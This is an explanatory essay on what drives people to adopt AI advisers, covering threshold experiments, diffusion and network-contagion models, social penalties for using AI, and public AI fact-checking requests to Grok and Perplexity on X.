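In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds for products that differed in how good they looked and how much about them was unknown. Each product was a lottery, presented as a risky box of 40 balls. Each of 399 participants could keep a safe box worth 100 points or adopt the product by switching to the risky box. Switching meant drawing one ball at random, worth 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange.

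In attractive products, 90% of the visible balls were blue, and in unattractive ones 50% were. The researchers also hid the colours of none, a quarter, half or all of the balls. This made seven products, because attractive and unattractive products looked the same when every ball was hidden. For each product, participants decided whether they would switch if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of four other participants did. They knew the others might have seen different information about the product.

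After participants made their decisions, Lazzaro and colleagues put each one in a group with four others, picked one product and counted how many of the four had adopted it. The participant's decision for that number determined the payment, so nobody could gain by answering untruthfully. Because each person answered for every number of adopters, the method also avoids the error of averaging over groups that respond differently.

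For attractive products, hiding half the balls changed the results as follows.

| | Nothing hidden | Half the balls hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold, in adopting peers | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| People with a threshold of 0 or 1 | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| People whose choice depended on their peers | 14.0% | 57.6% |

The average thresholds understate the resistance because they leave out people who refused the product however many peers adopted it. Even so, they show a large effect of uncertainty, larger than the payoffs can justify. When half of the attractive product's 40 balls were hidden, 18 of the visible ones were blue. Even if every hidden ball had been orange, switching would have paid 135 points on average, against 100 for the safe box. Yet only about a third of participants would have switched when at most one peer had done so. People may similarly hold back from an AI adviser that is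 worth using even on a pessimistic view of its quality.

Peers' choices also influenced participants when those choices gave them no new information about the product. The average threshold for the unattractive product with nothing hidden was 1.83, although participants could see that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that people may have been close to indifferent, unsure how much they valued the gamble, or simply going along with the majority. Better information about a tool's accuracy might therefore lower thresholds without removing them.

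A separate group of 101 people made the same choices without hearing anything about peers. For nearly every product, people who knew that none of their four peers had adopted it were less likely to adopt it than people who knew nothing about their peers. If Ben's employer tells him that nobody on his team has tried the new assistant, he may be less likely to try it than if the employer had said nothing.

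People differed widely in how many peers they needed before adopting a product. The products and the personal characteristics that the researchers measured explained 35% of the variation in these thresholds among adopters. Adding each person's general tendency to need many or few peers raised this to 60%. Every product, even the least appealing, had some people who needed at most one peer, which also matters for whether long ties help it spread. An AI tool could therefore spread through single contacts among some people while others wait for several.

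The hidden balls are a reasonable analogy for what Ben doesn't know about an adviser's accuracy, so thresholds should be lower for a forecaster with a public record than for a career adviser whose advice nobody can test. But participants had to decide at once about a single draw, while Ben can put off the decision for a year or try a free tool on a question he knows the answer to, which is like uncovering a few balls. The participants' peers might also have seen balls that the participants hadn't, whereas Ben's colleagues may know no more about career advice than he does.

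The lotteries also left out friendship, embarrassment and the chance to watch someone use the product. Because everyone had exactly four peers, the results can't show whether people respond to the number of peers who adopt or to the proportion. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty raises thresholds, but the figures of 0.30 and 1.59 are specific to lotteries using boxes of coloured balls.

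### Knowledge or imitation

Ana can influence Ben without setting an example, by telling him that the tool exists or teaching him how to use it. He might then adopt it even if she had stopped using it. Two well-known studies of financial products tried to separate this kind of influence from imitation.

In *The Diffusion of Microfinance* (2013), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues modelled how a new loan programme spread by word of mouth through 43 Indian villages. They estimated that households in the programme were seven times as likely to pass on information about it as informed households that stayed out. Even so, information from households that stayed out accounted for about a third of eventual participation. An informed household was no more likely to join if its informed friends had joined. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody randomly assigned friends to take out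 loans, but they suggest that friends influenced participation by spreading news of the programme and hardly at all by setting an example.

In an experiment in rural China, Cai, de Janvry and Sadoulet invited a random subset of farmers to intensive sessions that explained weather insurance (*Social Networks and the Decision to Insure*, 2015). Among farmers who had not attended, having one more friend who had attended increased purchases as much as a 13% price cut. Friends influenced them through what they knew about insurance, not through whether they had bought it. This was partly because farmers seldom knew what their friends had decided. They did respond when the researchers told them about other villagers' decisions.

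Most people already know that well-known chatbots exist, so hearing about them from a contact no longer matters much. A specialised forecasting tool is closer to the loan programme, because many people who could use it have never heard of it, and one contact is enough to tell them. One contact can also be enough to teach someone to use a tool, but it may take more if each user knows something different. Centola and Macy mention that a person can need two sources when each has only part of the information. For example, Ana might know how to word a claim for the fact-checker, while only Chloe has noticed that it misreads tables.

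If colleagues mainly pass on knowledge, a company can teach that knowledge in a training session, as the insurance researchers did. If people are waiting to see what their colleagues choose, training will help less, and the company would do better to show them that colleagues already use the AI adviser.

### Pressure to keep up

People can also adopt a tool because others have it, without learning anything about it or thinking any better of it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, found evidence of this among parents of teenagers. Their two main experiments had 1,992 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada. The parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave an amount for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or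 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

The researchers gave parents a reason to answer honestly. For those selected to receive a prize, they drew a random sum of money. Parents who had valued the subscription at more than this sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. The researchers used each parent's answer for the case closest to the actual level of use.

Parents would pay $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. They would therefore pay about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear when the researchers showed each parent only one case, with parents offering an average of $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%.

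Because of this rising demand, a parent may buy a subscription only once AI use among teenagers reaches a threshold, which depends on the price. For example, a parent who would pay $18 when 20% of teenagers use AI, and whose valuation rises at the average rate, would buy a $24 subscription once about 53% of teenagers use AI. If the subscription cost $15, the parent would already buy it at 20%.

If parents had taken other families' use of AI as a sign of quality, higher use should have improved their opinion of AI and made them less inclined to ban it from schools. Bursztyn and colleagues tested both predictions in further experiments and found no significant effect on either outcome. They concluded that parents were afraid of their children falling behind. Among parents who let their child use AI but would prefer a ban, about a fifth gave this kind of reason, making it the most common.

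Information about harm had almost the opposite effect. Some parents read that students with unrestricted access to a chatbot had later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. They became more pessimistic about AI, and 57% said they would prefer that no student use it, compared with 44% of other parents. But they would pay just as much for it. A stronger warning did reduce what parents would pay, though they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

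The evidence against learning is weaker than the evidence for an effect on demand. The first test of learning had 200 participants, and in the second, perceived quality rose slightly with use, by an amount chance could explain. The sample was also selective. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), the working paper that preceded the article, only 49.9% of respondents correctly answered a question testing whether they understood the payment rule, and the researchers excluded the rest. Because parents heard about teenagers across a whole state, the experiments can't show whether a second friend has more influence than the first.

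Bursztyn and colleagues found similar pressure for an AI tutor and an app that solves maths problems. This pressure seems likely to extend to advisers that give people an edge over competitors, such as a forecaster for traders or an assistant for job applicants. It seems less likely with a fact-checker, since Ben loses nothing when Chloe privately checks a claim. Where pressure drives adoption, a tool's popularity is poor evidence that it is trustworthy. The parents, for example, offered more money for AI as its use spread, but their opinion of it did not improve.

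### The social cost of using AI

Social pressure can discourage people from using AI at work. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants and found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and motivated, and that others do see them that way. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, reports that in the first experiment, participants imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary software. Those who imagined using AI had a stronger expectation that colleagues would see them as lazy and replaceable, and were less willing to mention using the tool. In the second, participants rated fictional employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague or no help.

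This penalty could produce a threshold because it depends on who is judging. In the third experiment, participants acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. Each colleague who adopts AI may therefore mean one fewer critic. Suppose Ben has ten colleagues and all the non-users disapprove of AI. If he can tolerate disapproval from at most seven people, he will start using it openly once three colleagues have.

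The penalty also gives people a reason to hide their use, so a tool could be common in an office where everyone believes it is rare. If Ben needs to see two users before he adopts the tool, and half the users in his office hide their use, there will typically have to be four users before he adopts it.

Professionals who take AI advice face a similar problem with clients. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants read advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) found that people also reduced the pay of workers who used AI.

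This penalty may not apply to every AI adviser. In Reif and colleagues' fourth experiment, it disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. Participants knew nothing about the people they judged beyond a short description, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague with a reputation for hard work. People who use an AI fact-checker may avoid most of the penalty because checking a claim is extra work, which is hard to mistake for laziness. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash at home, nobody sees them do it.

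The social penalty for using AI may also be shrinking. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that observers can infer less about someone from their AI use as it becomes standard. The paper doesn't measure this, but the argument fits the finding that AI users judge other users less harshly. The experiments by Reif and colleagues predate the rapid growth in near-daily use during 2026, so an office that would have penalised Ben then might not do so now.

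### When AI agents choose the tools

People may increasingly let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for them, choose their fact-checker or forecaster. The agent's threshold would then matter as well as theirs. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the thresholds of language models with those of people. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments, one on messaging apps and the other on policies for capturing carbon emissions. Each model played the role of an original participant, with the same age, education and income. The options differed in their features and in the percentage of friends who had already chosen them.

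From these choices, Hitz and colleagues estimated how much each person or model valued an option's features and how much weight they gave to friends. The threshold is the percentage of friends at which adopting becomes better than not adopting:

threshold = (value of not adopting − value of the option's features) ÷ weight on each percentage point of friends.

If not adopting a tool is worth 10 to someone, its features are worth 4, and each percentage point of their friends who use it adds 0.1, they need 60% of their friends to use it before they adopt it. Doubling the weight on friends to 0.2 lowers this threshold to 30%, as does raising the value of the features to 7.

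The models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. In the policy experiment, this fits the much greater weight they gave to friends. The percentage of friends in favour made up 51% of the total importance of all attributes for GPT, 32% for Gemini and 13% for people. Hitz and colleagues then simulated adoption in networks of school friends, starting with a random 1% of members. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT agents led to 2.22 times as many adoptions of a messaging app and 1.14 times as much support for a policy.

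Both models are now very old, and they were imitating survey participants, which is a different task from choosing a tool for a user. Current agents may give friends more weight or less. They could also have low thresholds for a better reason, which is that a capable agent could test a fact-checker on a hundred claims with known answers within a few hours and would then hardly need to know who else uses it. An agent that went by popularity instead could spread a poor tool quickly. Agents running on the same model might also make the same mistake, so a thousand of them choosing one forecaster could be little better evidence than a single agent choosing it.

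### Which features should raise or lower the threshold

The table shows whether each of five features of an AI adviser should raise or lower the number of users people wait for before relying on it. All five directions are inferences, because the experiments behind them either used other products or did not measure this number for AI advisers.

When use of an adviser is less visible, more people must be using it before Ben sees enough of them to rely on it himself, even though the number he needs to see stays the same. High stakes make bad advice more harmful, which is a reason to wait, but they also make good advice more valuable. A person with alarming symptoms and no doctor available may ask a chatbot immediately, whatever other people do.

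| Feature of the tool | Expected effect on the threshold | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trying it costs more money or effort | Higher | Lazzaro and colleagues found higher thresholds for less attractive lotteries |
| Answers are easier to check | Lower | Lazzaro and colleagues found lower thresholds when fewer balls were hidden |
| Use is more visible | Lower, counted in actual users; visible non-use may deter people | Untested for thresholds; people adopted lotteries less often when they knew that no peer had |
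| Mistakes have worse consequences | Higher, unless the person has no better source of advice | Untested; risk-averse people adopted fewer lotteries, but those who did adopt had no clearly higher threshold |
| Users risk their reputation | Higher for open use, little change for private use | Reif and colleagues found a penalty for using AI, but did not measure thresholds |

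## How the shape of a network helps or stops adoption

How far an AI adviser spreads depends on who knows whom as well as on how many users each person waits to see before adopting it, so two populations with the same thresholds can end up with very different numbers of users. One influential view is that simple contagions spread best through scattered ties and complex ones through close-knit groups. The claim about simple contagions has held up well, but the claim about complex ones depends on conditions that an AI adviser may not meet.

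### A ring of twenty people

Suppose twenty people sit in a circle, numbered clockwise from 1 to 20, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Person 1 knows 19, 20, 2 and 3. In each round, everyone who knows enough users of a fact-checker starts using it too.

If people adopt once one of their contacts uses the tool, and person 1 starts, then people 2, 3, 19 and 20 adopt in the first round. The tool spreads two places in each direction per round, so everyone has it after five rounds.

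If people adopt the tool only after two of their contacts use it, person 1 can't persuade anybody alone, so persons 1 and 2 start together in this example. Person 3 knows both and adopts. Person 4 knows only one of them, person 2, and has to wait for person 3 to adopt. The tool spreads by one person in each direction per round and reaches everyone in nine rounds.

Now person 1 loses touch with person 3 and befriends person 11, on the far side of the circle. If people need to know only one user to adopt, this long tie helps a lot. Person 11 adopts in the first round, the tool spreads from there as well, and everyone has it after three rounds. If people need to know two users, person 11 doesn't adopt in the first round, because person 1 is the only user they know. Losing the local tie also slows the spread, because person 3 now knows one user instead of two. The tool has to travel around the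 circle the other way, through 20, 19, 18 and so on, and doesn't reach person 3 until round 16. If person 2 then swaps person 20 for person 12, the tool doesn't spread at all, because no one else knows more than one user.

| Ties in the ring | One user is enough (person 1 starts) | Two users needed (persons 1 and 2 start) |
|---|---|---|
| All local | 5 rounds | 9 rounds |
| One replaced by a long tie | 3 rounds | 16 rounds |
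| Two replaced by long ties | 3 rounds | Nobody else adopts |

Centola and Macy used a ring like this to argue that long ties can be weak carriers of complex contagions. A shortcut for a complex contagion has to be wide, meaning that it contains several ties between the same two neighbourhoods. With a threshold of two, it takes three ties. If persons 1 and 2 both know person 11, then person 11 adopts. If person 2 also knows person 12, then person 12 adopts next, and the two of them can pass the tool on to their own neighbours. In general, a threshold of a requires

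a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2 ties,

which makes six for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four. Ties that form at random hardly ever line up like this, and each one that replaces a local tie weakens the path that the tool was already using. Centola's handbook chapter gives an example of two people who know each other directly, so that news passes between them in one step, but who are nine steps apart for a complex contagion.

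Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each of whom knew the eight people around them. When people adopted only after two of their contacts had, replacing a few local ties with random ones made no difference. Replacing more sped up adoption, and replacing still more slowed it again. Once about 10% of ties were random, adoption collapsed from at least 99% of people to less than 1%. When people needed three contacts to adopt first, adoption collapsed once about 3% of ties were random.

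### People whom one user can persuade

Everyone on the ring has about the same number of contacts, so it hardly matters whether the threshold is a number or a share of them. It matters a great deal in networks where the number of contacts varies. In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), Duncan Watts assumed that people adopt once a certain fraction of their contacts have. If that fraction is 18%, a single user can tip somebody with five contacts (one in five is 20%) but not somebody with six (one in six is about 17%). Watts called people whom one adopter can tip "vulnerable".

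In a large random network, hardly anyone has two adopting contacts at first, so a tool has to start by spreading through vulnerable people. Each of them who adopts exposes all their other contacts. Adoption can take off if each tie that leads from a user goes on to produce, on average, more than one further tie from a new user. In symbols, the condition is

Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z > 1,

where pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and the sum covers only vulnerable people. The chance that a tie leads to someone with k contacts is kpₖ/z, and that person has k − 1 other ties.

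With a threshold of 18% and an average of four contacts, the sum is about 1.7, so use can grow. With an average of eight, it is about 0.3, so use dies out, because most people have too many contacts for one user to make up 18% of them. A large cascade can start from one person only if the average is between about one and 5.8. Below that range the network is too fragmented, and above it people know too many non-users. Cascades are rare near the upper limit, but one that spreads through the vulnerable people can reach almost everybody, because the others then know several users.

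Dense connections stop people from adopting a tool only if contacts who don't use it make them less willing to try it, as happens when people are waiting for the tool to look normal. Centola and Macy suggest that a well-connected manager may hear of an innovation sooner than an isolated one but adopt it later.

Vulnerable people can also make a complex contagion behave like a simple one. Centola and Macy gave people different thresholds and 48 contacts each, and found that surprisingly few vulnerable people were enough to do this when the average threshold was two.

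### The health-forum experiment

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested how network shape affects real people. He recruited 1,528 participants through health websites and gave each an anonymous profile and six or eight "health buddies", who couldn't contact one another directly. When a participant joined an online health forum, each of their buddies got an email inviting them to join too. Only participants could find or use the forum, so advertising and outside friends couldn't influence them.

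Centola randomly assigned participants to two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies. He made the other kind by shuffling the ties, which left everyone with the same number of buddies but few in common. He ran six matched pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 members each, for three weeks. In each network, the first invitations went to the buddies of one randomly chosen member.

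In the clustered networks, an average of 54% of people joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and joining spread more than four times as fast. Because Centola assigned people at random, this is good evidence that the shape of the network caused the difference. It is also evidence of reinforcement. If joining were a simple contagion, the clustered networks should have done no better, because clustering wastes invitations on people who have already joined.

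The experiment is weaker evidence of how the reinforcement worked. Each buddy who joined triggered one email, so the second contact may have served only as a reminder, as in the coupon experiment. Participants were more likely to join after two invitations than after one, but that would be true even without reinforcement. A third invitation had a smaller effect, and a fourth had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people received so many. Joining can't have strictly required two invitations, because each network started from a single member and nobody else would have joined if everyone had waited for a second.

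Centola also recorded who came back to the forum, which few studies of contagion do. Fewer than 15% of people who joined after one invitation returned, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Several invitations may have made people more committed, but people who joined later may also have found a better forum, because members wrote most of its content. A fact-checker doesn't depend on its users for content, so the second person to use it in an office gets much the same product as the first.

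Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviours that are harder to adopt than joining a forum, such as dieting. By the same reasoning, it could matter more for relying on an AI adviser than for trying one. But his participants knew nothing about their buddies, while Ben knows which colleagues are worth copying.

### A small chance of adopting early

Dean Eckles and colleagues replied to the case against long ties in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*. They objected to strict thresholds because even studies that report complex contagion find that a substantial number of people adopt after one contact. They therefore kept the threshold but gave people who know only one user a small chance, q, of adopting in each round. With this change, long ties sped up adoption instead of slowing it.

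The model starts with a ring like the one above, in which two neighbours already use the tool. Everyone keeps their immediate neighbour on each side, but random ties replace the ties to people two places away. With a strict threshold of two, the tool would not spread. With a small q, people occasionally adopt before reaching the threshold, so the tool spreads slowly from neighbour to neighbour and the users form an unbroken block around the ring.

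Each user in the block also has about two long ties to random places. At first these ties all end at different people, each of whom knows only one user. As the block grows, two of the ties eventually end at the same distant person, who now knows two users and adopts. In a ring of n people, the block needs only slightly more than √n members for this to happen, which is about a thousand in a population of a million. The number is small for the same reason that two people are likely to share a birthday in a group of only 23. New blocks then form far from the first one.

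On the original ring, the number of rounds grows in proportion to n. With long ties it grows roughly in proportion to √n/q, which is much smaller in a large population as long as three conditions hold:

- The chance of early adoption must be well above 1/√n. For a million people that is one in a thousand. With a threshold of three, the corresponding figure is one in a hundred. The proof is for very large networks and ignores constant factors, so these figures are only rough guides.
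- There must be enough long ties, which means more than about √n. A handful of them break local paths without ever meeting at the same person, and so slow adoption down.
- People must seldom give the tool up. If users at the edge of a block keep quitting, the block can't grow.

The third condition explains why Centola and Macy reached the opposite conclusion even when they added an element of chance to their thresholds. In their model, people reconsidered in every round, so an early adopter was likely to stop before anyone joined them. According to Eckles and colleagues, long ties spread adoption faster only if adoption has some inertia.

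An AI adviser easily meets the first condition, since many people will try a free tool after hearing about it once. It may not meet the third. If Elif tries Ana's fact-checker, sees nobody around her using it and forgets it within a week, she won't be there as a second user when Farid hears about it from someone else. Long ties could then spread first use widely without spreading lasting use. The return visits in Centola's experiment suggest this could happen.

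Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on hundreds of real networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda to Facebook friendships at American colleges. A person always adopted after two contacts had, and did so 5% of the time after only one had. Randomly rewiring 10% of ties shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. Adding random ties also worked better than adding ties between friends of friends. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up adoption more than adding 25% more between friends of friends. The direction of the results held when the chance of adopting after one contact was only 0.1%, and when the threshold was half of a person's contacts.

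### Reach against reinforcement

In the main model used by Eckles and colleagues, users never stop influencing their contacts, so the tool eventually reaches everyone and only the speed of adoption varies. In the model of Wan and colleagues, a new user can persuade others only for a limited number of rounds, called the time of influence (T). The model's other parameters are a basic chance of adoption per contact (p₁), a reinforced chance (p₂) and the number of users at which reinforcement starts (i). A post recommending a chatbot has a short time of influence because it soon sinks down the feed, while a colleague who checks claims aloud in every meeting has a long one.

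Scattered ties reach more people than local ties do, but local ties give some people reinforcement from more than one user. If persons 1 and 2 in the ring of twenty use the tool and all ties are local, two people know both users and two more know one of them. If the ties are scattered, the two users will usually know six other people between them, none of whom knows both.

Suppose people have a 10% chance of adopting a tool if one of their contacts uses it and a 90% chance if two do. In the first round, the local network then produces an average of 2.0 new users and the scattered network only 0.6. For a second tool, with chances of 40% and 50%, the local network produces 2.2 and the scattered network 2.4. Both tools spread as complex contagions, but in that round the first gains more users on the local network and the second gains more on the scattered one.

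On a random network where everyone has k contacts, a tool keeps spreading if p₁ is above

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

On a random network, a tool can spread widely only if each new user persuades at least one other person on average. If everyone has ten contacts, the basic chance that a user persuades a contact has to be at least 11% with one round of influence, but only 2.3% per round with five. The reinforced chance, which applies once someone has met a second user, isn't part of this threshold because people on a random network seldom meet a second user early enough for it to matter. On a clustered network, a high reinforced chance can make up for a low basic one.

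Wan and colleagues simulated the full range of combinations in which p₂ is at least as high as p₁, and found four outcomes. Some tools spread further on the clustered network, some spread further on the random one, some hardly spread on either, and some reached nearly everyone on both, but faster on the random one. The clustered network increased adoption by at least 5% of the population, relative to the random one, in at most 22% of combinations. That maximum came from the conditions most favourable to clustering that they tried, with ten contacts, a threshold of two and a single round of influence. The share fell when influence lasted longer, the threshold was higher or people had more than ten contacts. When users stayed influential throughout, clustering helped only if a single user had practically no chance of persuading anyone.

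The 22% is a share of possible combinations and doesn't measure how common they are. If most real behaviours had a basic chance near zero and a reinforced chance near one, clustering would usually have the advantage. Wan and colleagues argue that such behaviours are rare. For clustering to have a 5% advantage, the reinforced chance had to be at least about twice the basic one, and they say that studies of peer influence seldom find a ratio that large.

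The coupon experiment, which two of the same researchers helped to run, did find that a second friend is more persuasive than the first. In this model, its estimates mean a basic chance of about 1% and a reinforced chance of about 5%. Even with that fivefold increase, the tool would not keep spreading on a clustered network. With ten contacts each and one round of influence, two neighbouring users would together persuade an average of only 0.5 people on that network, and fewer on the random one.

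Wan and colleagues also simulated Centola's experiment with networks of the same size and shape. For some values of the two probabilities, the forum spread only on clustered networks, as he had found. For others, it spread only on random networks, on both, or on neither. Several of Centola's design choices favoured clustered networks. People had few buddies, each new member sent one email that was easily buried, and his grids offered more paths around a person who refused than a ring does. Individual runs varied considerably at intermediate values, which matters because Centola had only six pairs of networks. His result is therefore credible for his forum but a poor basis for a general rule.

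Real networks fall between rings and random networks, with a mixture of local and long ties. Wan and colleagues found that some tools near the boundaries between the four outcomes spread further with such a mixture than at either extreme.

### Long ties and measured thresholds

All these models use thresholds or probabilities that the modellers chose. Lazzaro and colleagues instead used the thresholds they had measured in their lottery experiment. They placed 399 simulated people on a ring with four contacts each, gave each person a threshold drawn from the real participants' thresholds, and started with two neighbouring adopters. They then replaced more and more local ties with long ones, running 500 simulations at each stage.

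More long ties led to more adopters of the attractive lotteries, even when half of the balls were hidden. Hardly anyone adopted the unattractive lotteries or the one with every ball hidden, whatever the shape of the network. Long ties did not reduce adoption of any of the seven products.

These simulated people follow their thresholds strictly, without the randomness that Eckles and colleagues added. Long ties help because people's thresholds differ. Those who need only one adopter among their contacts, like Watts's vulnerable people, carry the product into new neighbourhoods, where it can gain enough users to persuade the more cautious. For the least appealing products, too few people adopt this easily, and long ties lead mostly to people who refuse. The benefit of long ties was also smaller in simulated populations of more risk-averse people.

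Rewiring 10% of ties in real networks of school friends and villagers made little difference to the spread of products with few or no hidden balls, since these already reached nearly everyone they could. The attractive product with half of its balls hidden gained the most. An AI adviser that seems useful but is hard to judge may benefit similarly, although a lottery is a very rough stand-in for one.

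Lazzaro and colleagues assigned thresholds at random across the network, but in real life people with low thresholds may cluster, for instance in a research department that tries every new tool. Long ties from that department would then lead mainly to people who want to see several others use a tool before they adopt it. Lazzaro and colleagues also suggest that Centola's forum may have had fewer people willing to join after one invitation. That would reconcile his result with theirs, but nobody measured his participants' thresholds.

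### When an AI adviser needs close groups

A complex contagion needs close groups to spread when one user persuades almost nobody, a second user makes persuasion much more likely, and users influence others only briefly. If a single user sometimes persuades others and stays influential, long ties usually spread the tool at least as far, and faster.

The later simulations probably overstate how much long ties help, because they treat a distant acquaintance as just as persuasive as a close colleague. In the coupon experiment, people were more easily persuaded by friends with whom they shared other friends. Centola and Macy tried a version in which long ties counted for half as much as local ones. A tool that people would adopt after one close friend did then required two acquaintances, and long ties hindered its spread much as they hinder a complex contagion.

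The answer may also differ between trying a tool and citing it openly. Trying a free fact-checker takes a minute, so one acquaintance at another firm could well be enough to prompt it, and long ties should help. Citing it openly in an office that disapproves of AI is closer to the strict-threshold case on the ring, where a lone user has no effect but a group of colleagues might. To find out which case applies, a company could track employees who have exactly one colleague using the tool and count how many start using it and how many still use it a few months later.

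## Uptake of AI fact-checking on X

Most chatbot use is private, but thousands of people on X ask AI to check claims in public threads every day, so researchers can collect both the questions and the answers.

### How a public fact-check works

Suppose Farid sees a post with a photo of a bombed school and doubts that it is real. He replies "@grok is this true?", and X's chatbot posts an answer beneath his question. Anyone who reads that far down the thread can see both the question and the answer. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that half of these answers arrived within 59 seconds in early 2026. The search company Perplexity runs a similar bot, which people tag as @AskPerplexity.

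Farid could also have asked in private. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a button on each post that opens an explanation on the user's own screen, and X has a separate tab for chatting with Grok. Both reach the same chatbot, but other users can't see Farid using it there, so they can't learn about it by watching him.

One user's public question to a chatbot can lead others to ask their own. The Indian news site The Quint describes a thread in which a user tagged Grok to check a post and Grok endorsed it. Another user then asked Perplexity, which gave the same answer. A third reworded the question and got a different response. The first tag may have shown the others how to ask, or they may have already known about the bots and distrusted Grok's answer.

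People may also find it easier to correct someone through a bot. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) found that people respond very differently to corrections made through Grok than to those made directly by a person, perhaps because the disagreement feels less personal. That could offset some of the damage to people's reputations from openly using AI.

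### The number of requests

The fullest count covers English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, February 2026) reports 1,671,841 such requests, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to Wack and Warren, the newest version of the working paper, *Fact-checking using AI* (September 2026), lowers the count to 1,555,275. That is about 6,400 a day.

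Other studies found that fact-checks made up a larger share of requests. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from March to May 2025. Users wanted to know whether something was true in 17.8% of them. Mei and colleagues found a share of 21.7% in the 41,735 English exchanges they sampled between August and November. The difference between 7.6% and 21.7% isn't evidence of growth, because the studies define a fact-check differently. Mei and colleagues, for example, could put one exchange into several categories.

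However, use seems to have grown. Wack and Warren drew a 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day for only a handful of phrases. In March, *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) put the number of people asking Grok for fact-checks at tens of thousands a day.

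Some of the increases were too sudden to have come from people gradually copying their friends. Users tagged Grok, for any purpose, in 7.1 million posts in the last week of August 2025, compared with an average of about 3.9 million a week over the three months that Mei and colleagues studied. The surge began around the day Grok's account posted a promotional video that got more than 78 million views, although Mei and colleagues can't be certain the video caused it.

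War had a similar effect. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted the answers in which Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Grok cited it in three answers on the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, 147 on the day of the attack and 214 the next day. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, with nearly two-thirds from the first two days of the war. Factnameh was also publishing more material for Grok to cite, so the figures are only a rough guide to demand.

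X also restricted public tagging of Grok to paying subscribers on 12 March 2026, while others could still use it privately, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Wack and Warren note that by October the restriction applied only at times of high demand. Public tagging could therefore have fallen after March without anyone losing interest in the tool.

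### How many people see the answers

Few people see most of the public AI fact-checks on X. The median answer in the study by Bobek and colleagues got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started the conversations. One reason is that people typically tag Grok several hours after a conversation begins, when most readers have moved on.

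A few answers get far more views than the rest, which raises the average to 147. Grok posted about 204,000 answers in English a day during that study, so together they got roughly 30 million views a day. A regular reader of popular threads could therefore see strangers tag Grok many times a week without ever seeing a friend do it. It is unknown whether a stranger's example influences people as much as a friend's, and this matters more on X than it would in an office.

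### One-time and repeated use

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users in their sample asked Grok only once, and 1.46% asked five times or more. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow".

Sampling could produce much of this pattern. Suppose every user tags Grok ten times, and a researcher samples one tag in twenty. About 79% of the sampled users would appear only once. Bobek and colleagues probably caught an even smaller fraction. Their sample has about 83,000 interactions from just under three months, while the February figures from Renault and colleagues imply about 22 million English interactions with the two bots over eight months. The 76.8% therefore can't show that most people tried Grok once and lost interest.

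The study covered the first twelve weeks after X integrated Grok, so someone who first tagged Grok in the last week had only a few days to do it again. Bobek and colleagues warn that the pattern may reflect early experimentation. Some users may have switched to asking in private, which would look the same as no longer using Grok.

Some people clearly used Grok a lot. Mei and colleagues collected only about one in 400 of the English exchanges, but 636 accounts appeared in their data at least four times.

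Repeat users were somewhat less interested in facts. In the data of Bobek and colleagues, fact-checks made up 15% of questions from users who appeared more than once, compared with 20.2% from users who appeared once. Attempts to debate something or find supporting arguments made up 18.6% of questions from repeat users, compared with 10.3% from the others. Some requests for fact-checks are also insincere. Wack and Warren had an AI model classify the requests in their sample, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who tags Grok to mock a politician has adopted the habit of tagging, but may not rely on the answer.

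### Republicans ask Grok and Democrats ask Perplexity

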